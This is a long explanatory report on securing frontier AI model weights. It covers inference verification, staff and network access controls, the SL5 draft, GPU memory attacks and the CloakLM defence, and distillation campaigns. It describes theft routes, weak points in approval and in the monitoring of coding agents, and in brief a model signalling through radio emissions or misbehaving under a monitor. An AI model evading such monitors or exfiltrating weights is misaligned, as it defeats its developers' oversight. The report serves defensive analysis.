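The seeds need similar protection. A thief who can choose them, or keep retrying until a convenient one comes up, could send data in answers that match perfectly. The paper's main description of the threat assumes that outside attackers can set seeds, but an appendix assumes that no attacker can influence them. The paper also recommends not letting users set seeds, and a company relying on the scheme would need to follow that advice.

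Even with all of this in place, the check covers only data hidden in the choice of words. It doesn't cover signals in the timing of replies, theft from developers' computers or backups, or distillation. It also doesn't help if the model reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour, since the trusted copy would give the same answer. The tests used only text, so they provide no evidence about images, audio or video.

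Speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up models, could also weaken the check. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model accepts or rejects them. Some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough, which gives a thief more tokens to choose from. The main tests used ordinary decoding, not speculative decoding.

The company also has to decide what to do about a mismatch. It could hold each answer until it passes the check and generate a new one if it fails, but that would mean checking every answer and delaying replies. Checking a sample afterwards takes less computation, but some data will have left by the time anyone responds. Rinberg and colleagues suggest slowing down the accounts involved and isolating machines that repeatedly produce suspicious answers.

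### Anthropic's prototype

Anthropic employee Keri Warr co-wrote all three papers on inference verification. In an October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets out its safety and security goals, the company said it had built its own prototype, which runs on production inference and checks that answers come from a specific set of weights. It gave no figures for how much traffic the prototype checks, how often it raises false alarms or how small a leak it could detect.

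While developing the prototype, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic. A digital signature lets the receiving system detect any change made to the tokens after the sender signed them. Anthropic said this had "already caught one extremely rare, benign integrity glitch". Because the signatures caught it, the glitch is little evidence of how well repeating the computation works. Signatures alone would not stop a thief who controlled the server that chooses the tokens, because that server could presumably sign altered ones.

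The project was originally called "provable inference". Anthropic now prefers "inference verification" because it wants high confidence that nobody has tampered with its tokens and thinks there are several ways to achieve this.

Such checks can also catch accidental faults, which may be a stronger reason to run them every day than the threat of a rare theft. Karvonen and colleagues recall a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It kept the model from choosing the most likely tokens, so Thai or Chinese characters sometimes appeared in replies to English prompts. In their tests, about 300 tokens were enough to detect that a server was running a model compressed to four bits per weight.

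### Marks that identify a stolen copy

If a thief gets the weights out, the developer could still trace the copy with the forensic watermarks that Brown and colleagues favoured. They added each watermark by making very small changes to randomly chosen weights in one layer of a model. The changes encode a 128-bit mark that can record when and where the developer made that copy, for example in a particular data centre. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on a single GPU, so a developer could give each server a different one. If a stolen copy turned up, the developer could use the mark to identify which server to investigate and to support a legal claim.

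The mark has to survive changes to the weights, since a thief may train the model further. Brown and colleagues encoded it in changes that should interfere as little as possible with such training, and added an error-correcting code. After they fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the encoded bits were wrong, and the code recovered the full mark. This is a fairly mild test, since repairing a heavily compressed copy of a small model in the same paper's compression experiments took a billion tokens of training, about 800 times as many.

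The researchers did not test whether a thief could remove the mark on purpose. Reading the mark also requires access to the suspect weights, so it would be of little use against a thief who ran the model in secret.

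## Controls on who and what can reach the weights

Egress limits and inference verification matter only once a thief has taken over a server that holds the weights. Most of a developer's other controls are meant to stop thieves before that point. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes ten "notable" controls on access to weights, and Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 repeats the list.

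Anthropic chose its controls by first working out how a theft might happen. In its May 2025 report, it named six attack vectors. Four are ways of getting in: compromising an employee's laptop or phone, tampering with software or services that the company depends on, breaking into an office or coercing staff, and attacking the company's cloud servers directly. The fifth is privilege escalation, in which an attacker turns limited access into wider access, and the sixth is exfiltration, in which the attacker moves the weights out of the company's systems.

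### From a staff laptop to the weights

Suppose an attacker sends a malicious file to an engineer at Anthropic, hoping to steal a copy of the weights. The table shows where the ten controls act in this attack.

| What the attacker tries to do | Controls that act |
|---|---|
| Run malicious software on the laptop | List of approved software |
| Log in as the engineer | Hardware security keys, approved devices, approved network locations, hourly re-authentication |
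| Move from ordinary systems to sensitive ones | Network segmentation |
| Open the weights | Two-party control |
| Copy the weights out | Storage restrictions, egress limits |
| Stay unnoticed throughout | Centralized monitoring |

Company laptops can be set to block any program that isn't on a list of approved software. This doesn't depend on recognising malware, so it also stops malware that nobody has seen before. Anthropic said only that the control, together with its detection software, blocks "less sophisticated malware". A more skilled attacker could exploit a flaw in an approved program or slip malicious code into an update to one. To guard against tampered updates, Anthropic scans the outside software it uses, checks signatures on the software it builds, and requires extra reviews for some code changes.

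AI coding agents are a newer difficulty because an approved agent writes and runs its own commands. Anthropic's staff usually see an agent's command before it runs, unless they have already allowed that type of command. Anthropic says this review appears weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task, probably because staff almost never see a malicious one. For more than 90% of employees, a Claude model also reads at least 10% of their agents' code edits and commands. This produces about 10,000 alerts a week. Other models filter and summarise the alerts, and a researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. In one test, the monitor caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks. Anthropic built it to catch a misbehaving model, but it might also detect an agent that an outsider had hijacked.

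Instead of using malware, the attacker could send the engineer a link to a fake login page. A hardware security key protects against this. It is a small device that answers a challenge from the site the user is logging in to, and the answer works only for that site's web address, so a fake page at another address gets nothing it can use. The key doesn't protect the token that the site gives the browser after login, however, and anyone who copies the token can usually act as the engineer until it expires.

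Three more controls make a stolen token less useful. Systems containing weights accept logins only from devices that Anthropic manages, which rules out the kind of home computer hackers used to reach LastPass. Sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved network locations, so the token shouldn't work from the attacker's own machines. Users of privileged cloud accounts also have to log in again every hour.

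These controls help much less if the attacker controls the engineer's laptop while the engineer is working, because the requests then come from an approved device in an approved place and the engineer renews the session. Even without renewal, an attacker copying one gigabyte per second could take the 3.6-terabyte model in Brown and colleagues' example in exactly an hour, so the session limit does little without an egress limit.

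The attacker still has to get from the laptop to the systems that hold the weights. Network segmentation blocks traffic between environments of different sensitivity unless a rule allows it. The rules have to allow some traffic, and engineers who change the infrastructure can open a path by mistake. Anthropic therefore runs automatic tests on new infrastructure code to check, for example, that two machines that should be isolated from each other can't exchange traffic. These tests catch only violations of rules that someone has written down.

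Under two-party control, an employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical key and give a reason, and a second person must approve the request when it is made. The system then grants access for a limited period. A thief who has hijacked one account therefore still needs someone else's approval.

The second person is the weak point. The two might collude, and US government guidance reprinted in Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft suggests rotating the approvers to make this harder. But an outside attacker could try without an accomplice, by sending a request from a hijacked account. The request would carry a real colleague's name, and an approver who has seen many honest requests may not look closely at another plausible one. Anthropic's experience with agents' commands suggests this is a real risk. The company has not said how often approvers turn requests down.

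Two-party control also covers only people who ask for access. The servers that answer customers always hold the weights in memory, so an attacker who takes one over through a software flaw can reach the weights without anyone's approval.

An attacker who can open the weights still needs somewhere to put them. Anthropic uses its cloud providers' policy tools to stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside its perimeter. This blocks what might be the easiest theft, copying the files to the attacker's own account with the same cloud provider. The attacker has to send the data out over the network instead, where the egress limits apply.

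Anthropic's monitoring system collects logs from across the company and looks for unusual patterns. The company also sets up honeypots, decoys that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch. Monitoring is more useful when the other controls force an attacker to move slowly and try several routes.

Anthropic gives no figures for how often any of these controls would stop a capable attacker. The ten controls also provide fewer than ten independent layers of protection. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for two independent layers, but an attacker who controlled one engineer's laptop would weaken the hardware key, the device check, the location check and the session limit together, so those four are closer to one layer than to four. Two-party control and the egress limits matter more because they don't depend on that laptop.

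### Whom the ASL-3 standard was built to stop

Anthropic did not design the ASL-3 Security Standard to stop everyone. The table combines the descriptions in its 2025 and 2026 reports.

| Group | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Non-state attackers | Hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations and corporate spies | About ten groups with state-level resources that can build new attack chains using zero-days |
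| States | Broad attacks that aren't aimed at Anthropic in particular | Programmes that target Anthropic, for example with new attack chains or by compromising staff |
| Insiders | Staff with no access to systems that process weights | "Sophisticated insiders" |

Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders as people who have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them. The definition is based on access rather than skill, so an employee who can put in a request under two-party control is a "sophisticated insider" even if they know nothing about hacking. The control may well stop such a person, but ASL-3 doesn't guarantee it. RAND's SL3 does cover insiders, so ASL-3 is less demanding on this point.

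Anthropic has given two reasons for leaving these attackers out. Under the policy in force in May 2025, it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not make the excluded outside attackers much more dangerous. That made some sense because the standard addressed the danger that people with basic scientific training might use a model to make weapons, and a state with its own weapons programme needs less help. This reason gets weaker as models improve, because a state would have plenty of use for a model that could speed up AI research or find flaws in other countries' computer systems. The February 2026 report says more bluntly that stopping sophisticated insiders and capable states would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

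The distinction between ordinary criminals and the ten or so exceptional groups also depends on new zero-day attacks being hard to develop, which progress in AI could change. According to ai.rud.is, AI's offensive hacking ability was the biggest reason for the changes in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, including those in its appendix on weight security. If models make it easy to find flaws and combine them into an attack, many more groups will be capable of attacks that the standard assumed only about ten could carry out.

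Anthropic plans to watch insiders more closely. By January 2027 it wants to have central records of all its critical AI development work, and to have AI systems search them for suspicious behaviour by employees and models.

### OpenAI, Google and Meta

Public accounts of OpenAI's and Meta's defences cover staff and buildings more than servers. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation from November. OpenAI tightened its corporate security in 2025 and hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, to run it from August. It has also recruited from the CIA. Its offices now have turnstiles and walled-off "tented spaces", and private and public meeting rooms are in separate areas with different access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior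 vice-presidents need approval to visit.

Anthropic told the newspaper that it vets staff strictly and monitors them for insider risk. It has hired people from the US intelligence community for this work. In a securities filing that Constantin quotes, the company says that people using false identities have applied for jobs there and that it expects more to do so. Most of the controls on the laptop would do little against a spy who got such a job, because the spy would have a genuine key, an approved laptop and access to the approved network. Anthropic would have to rely mainly on vetting, two-party control and monitoring.

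This reporting doesn't show whether OpenAI or Meta requires a second approval before anyone opens the weights, or how either company separates its networks. Google's practice is even harder to judge from it. But all three of the largest US developers have had some contact with the work on SL5. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief and a former security chief of Google DeepMind for contributing to their draft, but note that this doesn't imply endorsement.

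### Rented data centres and shared chips

A developer can control its own laptops and networks, but it often runs its models on someone else's hardware. Anthropic uses the commercial clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and offers versions of its models for US national security customers on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. In its 2025 report, Anthropic required outside hosts to have equivalent controls, though a developer still has to trust its hosts to apply them. These controls include multi-party code review, audit logs, protection against insiders and approval for access to model deployments.

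Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, describe three ways of stealing weights from rented GPUs without breaking into the developer's own software:

- Another machine in the data centre reads the GPU's memory over the link that joins the GPU to its host computer, at moments when the link is idle.
- Another customer's GPU on the same high-speed network reads the memory directly.
- Someone with physical access plugs a device into the server and records the data passing between the host and the GPU.

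Each method gives the attacker raw bytes without any record of which part of the model they belong to. The attacker can usually still work out where each layer begins and ends, because common software for running models stores the weights in long unbroken blocks and loads them in a predictable order. The weights also stay in the same place for long periods while the service runs.

Confidential computing stops some of these attacks by keeping the weights encrypted until they reach a protected region of the GPU's memory. It also encrypts the data moving between GPUs in the same protected group. But Jain and colleagues explain that the weights stay unencrypted in that memory, because decrypting them at every step would be too slow. Someone who could physically probe the memory might still read them.

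The largest group of chips that Jain and colleagues describe confidential computing protecting is a single rack of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips. Traffic between racks is not protected, and if a model runs across several machines, one machine without the feature breaks the protection for that model. They cite earlier measurements of roughly 10–20% added delay, and say that most inference runs without confidential computing.

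Thiergart and colleagues find further gaps in the chips on sale. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a secure environment in the host's processor to protect the GPU's memory, so a flaw there could expose the weights. Chip makers also do not aim to defend against physical attacks. And no current product stops an attacker from combining permitted operations to leak data. Possible remedies include having the chip check that operations run in an approved order, or allowing only larger bundles of operations that have been checked in advance.

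CloakLM takes a different approach and tries to make stolen memory hard to read. It is a piece of software that does three things:

1. It fills the link between the host and the GPU with harmless traffic, leaving less room for an attacker's.
2. It loads the model's layers in a random order.
3. It scatters the weights around the GPU's memory in pages of two megabytes, and can reshuffle them from time to time.

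The legitimate software keeps a map of where everything is, so the model works as before. An attacker without the map gets something like a book with its pages out of order and no page numbers.

Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM by copying a GPU's memory and trying to rebuild the model. They gave the attacker the model's architecture and at least one correct answer to check against. Without CloakLM, the attacker could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of a Llama model in about eight hours. With it, the attacker could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time. In a simulation of the recording attack on a small model that sorted inputs into two classes, the rebuilt model's accuracy fell from about 90% to about 50%, no better than guessing. The extra traffic raised the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

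The method added little delay. Loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte, and each shuffle took about 1.5 seconds per GPU. When the software reshuffled the memory only once every thousand steps or so, the researchers measured no slowdown in the answers.

The 64-megabyte result depends heavily on the simulated attacker's method of trying different page orders until the model gave the right answer. Sixty-four megabytes is 32 pages, which can go in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders, far too many to try. But an attacker who could tell when a single page was in the right place would need at most 32 + 31 + … + 1 = 528 attempts. The tests didn't address the important question of whether the weights contain enough of a pattern to allow this. A thief would also have much longer than eight hours, because they would already have all the bytes. Jain and colleagues describe their goal as "cost imposition,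 not secrecy", and expect that determined attackers may eventually find a way around the method.

CloakLM also relies on the host computer being trustworthy, because an attacker who controls the host's operating system can read the map. Confidential computing protects against an untrustworthy host but leaves the memory unencrypted, so the two methods cover different attacks and a developer could use both. For especially sensitive settings such as national security, *AI Security Priorities* proposes new hardware to protect weights more strongly than today's confidential computing.

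The problem remains when a developer builds its own data centres, although it then has fewer outsiders to trust. In October 2026, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of the underlying machines. It said these matter more as it builds its own sites and runs more of its software directly on the hardware.

### What SL5 would require

The SL5 draft, which is meant to defend against top-priority state operations, comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. The task force has brought in about 100 engineers and security specialists from AI companies, government and data centre firms. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 therefore concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. RAND similarly said in 2024 that adequate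 security might require investment to start immediately.

The draft builds on several ideas that Anthropic already uses, but takes them much further.

| | Anthropic, 2025–2026 | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Separate segments and capped outgoing traffic | No connection to outside networks |
| Software | Only approved programs run on staff devices | Only tested and signed code runs where the weights are |
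| Approval | A second employee approves access | Two people authorise critical work on weights, at least one of them from the most trusted tier of staff |
| Premises | Layered office security and guest management | Shielded rooms with at least two authorised people present |

The draft places security controls on the AI chip itself. Anthropic's software list applies to employees' devices, whereas in the draft the chips that process the weights also run only signed code. The host computer cannot access the chip's memory, even if an attacker fully controls the host. Data arrives encrypted, and the chip decrypts it internally and encrypts the results before the host can access them. Each chip also has a secret key, built in during manufacture, that it uses to prove its identity and which software it started with.

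The rules for buildings come from US government standards for rooms that hold secret intelligence. The rooms have soundproofed walls and normally no windows, and people enter through a pair of interlocking doors that admits one person at a time. Nobody may bring in a wireless device. The racks that process the weights need shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. One purpose is to block side-channel attacks that use a machine's radio emissions. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model might vary those emissions to send a message.

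Staff fall into five tiers. Everyone fills in a background form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the company screens them again every 13 to 18 months. People in the higher tiers must report foreign contacts and travel, and those in the top tier also accept restrictions that apply after they leave. Only the top tier may enter the shielded rooms without an escort.

The draft leaves several problems unsolved. A private company can't investigate its staff the way a government can, so Thiergart and colleagues think government involvement may be necessary. They are unsure whether any encryption equipment can protect long-distance links between sites from the strongest states. They also ask how much a company's certification of its own buildings is worth. Chips with all the required features may not be available in time, since chipmakers have to design those features in years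 ahead.

### Air gaps and their cost

An air gap removes the direct network route that most remote attacks rely on, because a hacker can't send commands to a machine that has no path to the internet, or receive data from it. The air gap in the SL5 draft surrounds both the weight enclaves and the wider network for working on the most sensitive models, including encrypted links between the company's own protected sites.

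Even isolation leaves some routes open. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists digital access to air-gapped networks among the known kinds of attack, along with leaked signals. An isolated AI company also has to keep bringing in training data, code and replacement hardware, any of which a state could tamper with. The draft requires the company to hold outside data in a separate area while software screens it and people review suspicious items. But Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening does not work against sophisticated attackers. Malicious data might sabotage the model or turn it against its owner, though a thief would still need a way to get the weights out.

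The larger objection to air gaps is that they would hinder the company's work. Researchers could not write and run code interactively inside a weight enclave, since all code must first pass tests and be signed. To limit the damage, the draft would allow quick experiments elsewhere on the isolated network, where the code can't touch the most sensitive weights. That doesn't help with work that needs the weights themselves, such as training and mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. The strictest security would therefore slow some safety research too.

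Nobody has published a good estimate of the cost of isolated networks. Anthropic made it the subject of one of its "moonshot" security projects in 2026. In May, the company postponed the first phase from the middle of the month to the end of September to work on more ordinary security improvements. It also said its early discussions had left it "skeptical" that isolated networks were feasible in the next one to two years.

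In October, Anthropic reported that it had built prototype isolated environments and was running work in them to test how much productivity it would lose, but it gave no figure. The company had not focused on corresponding physical security, so the prototypes tested working conditions more than protection against a state. But it had started putting some of the controls into its real systems, and it planned to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future". This report is more hopeful than the one in May, although Anthropic didn't say that the whole company could work this way.

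Timing makes the cost harder to avoid. The SL5 draft is written for a company that is close to automating AI research, because a rival state would then have the strongest reason to steal its models. Anthropic writes in its roadmap that its systems could plausibly fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, including in AI, as soon as early 2027. The task force's target date for making SL5 available is at least a year later.

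## Copying a model through its answers, and the measures against it

The controls described so far do little against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. The rival uses the public service like any other customer, so two-party control and network segmentation don't apply. Inference verification doesn't detect distillation because every answer is what the model should have produced. Egress limits are far too loose to prevent it. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts roughly 10,000 transcripts as enough for a successful attack. Even at 100 kilobytes each, those would total one gigabyte, and the model in Brown and colleagues' example is 3,600 times as large.

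### What distillation copies

In the simplest form of distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model (the teacher) and trains a weaker one (the student) to give similar answers. Leading companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

A teacher can also help without being imitated, by writing practice tasks for the student or marking its attempts. Anthropic found that the Chinese company DeepSeek was having Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, so that Claude supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning. Another Chinese company, Zhipu, used Claude to score, filter and clean training data.

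The most valuable material is usually the teacher's reasoning, the long chain of thought that many models now write out before they answer. A student trained only on finished answers gets the solution to a hard programming problem but not the steps that led to it. Better reasoning also helps with almost every other task. Anthropic said in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that its own research had found that a distilled model could help people achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even if the copied exchanges contained little about either. A developer therefore can't prevent this just by withholding answers on dangerous subjects.

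The student has its own weights and only approximates the teacher. Its developer still needs a reasonably good starting model, chips and engineers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the benefits of distillation "very jagged". They can be very large for an ability that a company hasn't yet built the means to train, and smaller elsewhere.

Copying a model through its answers does not copy the filters and monitoring on the original developer's servers, and neither does stealing its weights. A company collecting useful answers also has little reason to collect refusals for the student to learn from. The student's developer could add its own safeguards, but Anthropic complains in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that developers have released distilled models without safeguards in proportion to the models' abilities.

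### Whether to call it theft

US officials and companies often call unauthorised distillation stealing. The word is open to reasonable objections, since distillation is a standard training method, the weights never leave the developer's servers, and the developer can still sell the same model. Interconnects adds that most distillation is "rather benign" and consists of customers using a model to process and refine data they already have.

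The case for calling this copying theft is stronger when it rests on how companies get access to the model. Anthropic says that the networks supplying Chinese companies open accounts with false identities and stolen cards, and use stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a model at a customer's expense. Using someone else's key is plainly theft, but the immediate victim is the key's owner. A company that pays for its own account but breaks the terms of service has not stolen its access.

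Anthropic's August 2026 risk report defines a "distillation attack" as unauthorised, systematic extraction of transcripts to train a separate model, by getting around controls such as regional restrictions (quoted in thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report*). Under this definition, the same training run could be an attack or an ordinary business arrangement, depending on whether the developer had agreed to it. thezvi rejects the view that distillation should be allowed or even celebrated, calling it neither moral nor practical.

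"Unauthorised copying" describes the practice better than "theft of a model", though the term matters less for security than the result. Another company gets some of the model's abilities, and the original developer can't take them back.

### The campaigns that Anthropic reported

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. In September, it said it had since disrupted further campaigns by seven companies. The table shows Anthropic's figures alongside the companies that US government agencies named the same month.

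| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Named by US agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days | Yes |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | Yes |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days | Yes |
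| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days | No |
| SenseTime | None | No figure | No |
| StepFun | None | None | Yes |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total. Some of that increase may come from better detection. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a company learned. For example, most of the 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over ten days in June went to cleaning up reasoning that Zhipu had already extracted.

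Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured. At its peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day. Anthropic says Alibaba used the reasoning it collected from two Opus models to train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen models.

Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek both secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and saved exchanges for training. The requests included customers' data. One person, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a single individual, apparently believing that it was going to Moonshot's Kimi model. Xiaomi also sent saved conversations from its users through Claude. The material the three companies relayed included names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people,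 many of whom were using services popular in the United States and Europe.

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, payment patterns, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. In February it said some of these details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic hasn't published the records. The company also competes with the firms it accuses and has used the campaigns to argue for US export controls on advanced chips. These are reasons to want confirmation from someone else, though they don't make the accusations false.

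### The US government's warning and China's reply

The US government has supported the main accusation. In April 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House official Michael Kratsios said such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the White House's claim "pure slander". Anthropic's February post contains no response from the three companies it names.

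In a joint advisory published in September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI said that six firms had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies called distillation the core of these firms' development strategy. They also said that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data.

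Some details in the advisory are hard to follow. According to the advisory, DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models by copying American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those two came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of V3, but then the advisory's dates would be wrong. Moonshot supposedly copied GPT-oss-20b, among other models, but OpenAI had published that model for anyone to download, so Moonshot wouldn't have needed to evade any restrictions to use it.

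Despite these problems, the evidence that large campaigns took place is fairly strong. It is much less certain how much the Chinese companies' progress depends on those campaigns. The agencies' answer, "core", is quite different from Interconnects' answer, "jagged", and counting exchanges can't show which is right. A better test would compare two versions of the same model, one trained with the copied data and one without, but only the Chinese companies could run it on their own models.

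### Keeping distillers off the service

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The ban has created a market for resellers, known as "transfer stations", that pass requests through accounts elsewhere. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

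Anthropic can require a customer to prove their identity if it suspects resale or use from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran, and it bans accounts that don't comply. It has also tightened the checks on educational, security research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters had exploited most often. These checks work better against invented customers than against someone using a key stolen from a real company, since that company would probably pass them.

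To detect this kind of copying, a developer has to look at many accounts together. A single prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning is ordinary, but tens of thousands of variations sent from hundreds of accounts suggest that someone is building a training set. Anthropic uses classifiers, models trained to recognise such patterns, and tries to trace groups of accounts to one organisation so that it can ban them together.

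The number of requests from a single account can be a poor sign of copying. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign averaged about 850 requests per account per day. That is a lot for one person, but an automated coding tool might send as many. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day, which is about what an occasional user might send.

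Bans also can't stop companies from buying transcripts. Some resellers save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them, and Anthropic says SenseTime bought such data. The customers may have been using Claude for ordinary work, in which case their requests would contain no sign of distillation. Anthropic also says MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, probably to collect such conversations.

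One company's defences can also lead copiers to target another company's models. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, but Anthropic's safeguards against cyberattacks made the results worse. Its staff then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, specifically because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. This supports the agencies' recommendation that AI companies, cloud providers and resellers share information about suspicious activity.

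### Making the answers less useful

Since some distillers will always get in, Anthropic also tries to make what they collect less useful. Since Claude Opus 4, it has by default shown customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original. The summary conveys roughly what the model considered but leaves out much of the detail that a student model could learn from.

Claude also writes short passages between actions, for example after reading a file and before changing it. These passages, which Anthropic calls connector text, can reveal much of the same reasoning. With Fable 5, Anthropic began using a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rewrite every passage of 50 to 500 tokens as a shorter paraphrase.

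Hiding the reasoning is difficult because the model needs access to its earlier reasoning when a conversation continues. Anthropic's servers therefore return a reference that a customer's software can send back with the next request. Moonshot and DeepSeek used these references to recover the full text of the reasoning. Anthropic responded in Fable 5.1 by preventing new API accounts from changing the parts of a conversation that come before the reasoning.

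Attackers can also fail many times and still succeed. One company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different way of getting at its reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the company then used the few methods that worked in a larger campaign. A defence that stopped 99.9% of the methods would still have left the company with about 12 that worked.

### How well the defences work

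Anthropic's August risk report counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and training on them brings a real improvement on tests of abilities that Anthropic considers high-risk, namely coding, offensive hacking and biology. The tests are "agentic", meaning that the model has to carry out a task over many steps instead of answering a single question.

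Anthropic tested summarised reasoning and rewritten connector text by attempting distillation itself. It trained base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, on transcripts from its real service. The defences clearly reduced how much the models improved at coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. This account comes from ai.rud.is, which doesn't give the size of the reductions.

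The mixed biology results are a concern because a copied model without safeguards could be especially dangerous in biology. The tests measured how much a distiller could learn from transcripts with the defences in place. A distiller who bypassed the defences would have better material to learn from, and Anthropic described them as "not yet highly robust" to deliberate bypass. A bug also weakened the rewriting of connector text on one part of the service for a few days after Fable 5's launch.

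Coverage was another weakness. According to ai.rud.is, the defences applied only to Fable 5 at the end of the period the report covers. This presumably means both defences together, since summarised reasoning began with Opus 4. The campaigns that Anthropic described in September mostly targeted Opus models, so the main targets lacked the strongest defences.

In October, Anthropic said early evidence suggested that new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. This is the same reduction, so the percentage probably refers to reasoning and not to final answers, which distillers can still use for training. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises.

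In *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, on the Chinese news site DoNews, 杨 (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the new system's robustness with that of its safeguards against helping people make biological weapons. If the comparison holds up against attackers who have had time to adapt, this is a large improvement in two months from "not yet highly robust".

Even a 99% reduction might not be enough against the largest campaigns. One percent of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges is about 1.5 million, or 150 times the number of transcripts in Anthropic's definition of a successful attack. The comparison is rough because an exchange can be much shorter than a transcript and the 99% refers to reasoning. But Anthropic has said that distillation can significantly improve a model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The new defences probably make copying slower and more expensive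 without ending it.

Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as other ways of getting a model's abilities become harder, according to ai.rud.is. Measures that keep a company from learning much from Claude's answers would therefore give it more reason to want the weights.

### What ordinary customers lose

Customers usually pay for all of a model's reasoning tokens but see only a summary, which makes it harder to find out why an answer is wrong. This matters more when the model is acting as an agent, because someone watching it needs to notice a bad plan before the agent carries it out. A summary written by a smaller model may leave out the one sentence that would have revealed the problem. thezvi, who supports the defences, counts this loss of visibility as a drawback and notes that users get an "impoverished version" of even the connector text.

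Some honest customers will also have requests blocked. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) puts the false-positive rate of Anthropic's classifiers below 0.1%, but adds that customers may have to pay for a blocked request even though they get no response. If the rate is per request and close to that limit, an agent that makes 1,000 requests during a long task would have about one blocked by mistake on average. Mistakes will probably be more common for customers whose requests resemble a distiller's, such as a teacher who asks for every step of a proof or a researcher who studies how models reason, than for someone who asks for a recipe.

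The US agencies also recommend that companies "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers, so that the copied data is worth less. This works only if the recipient doesn't find out, so a company can't warn the customers it suspects. Anthropic's September list of defences doesn't include the method. A wrongly suspected customer can notice a blocked request, but if a developer altered the answers instead, the customer could use faulty code or bad analysis without any sign that the model could have done better.

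## What developers publish about their security and what they withhold

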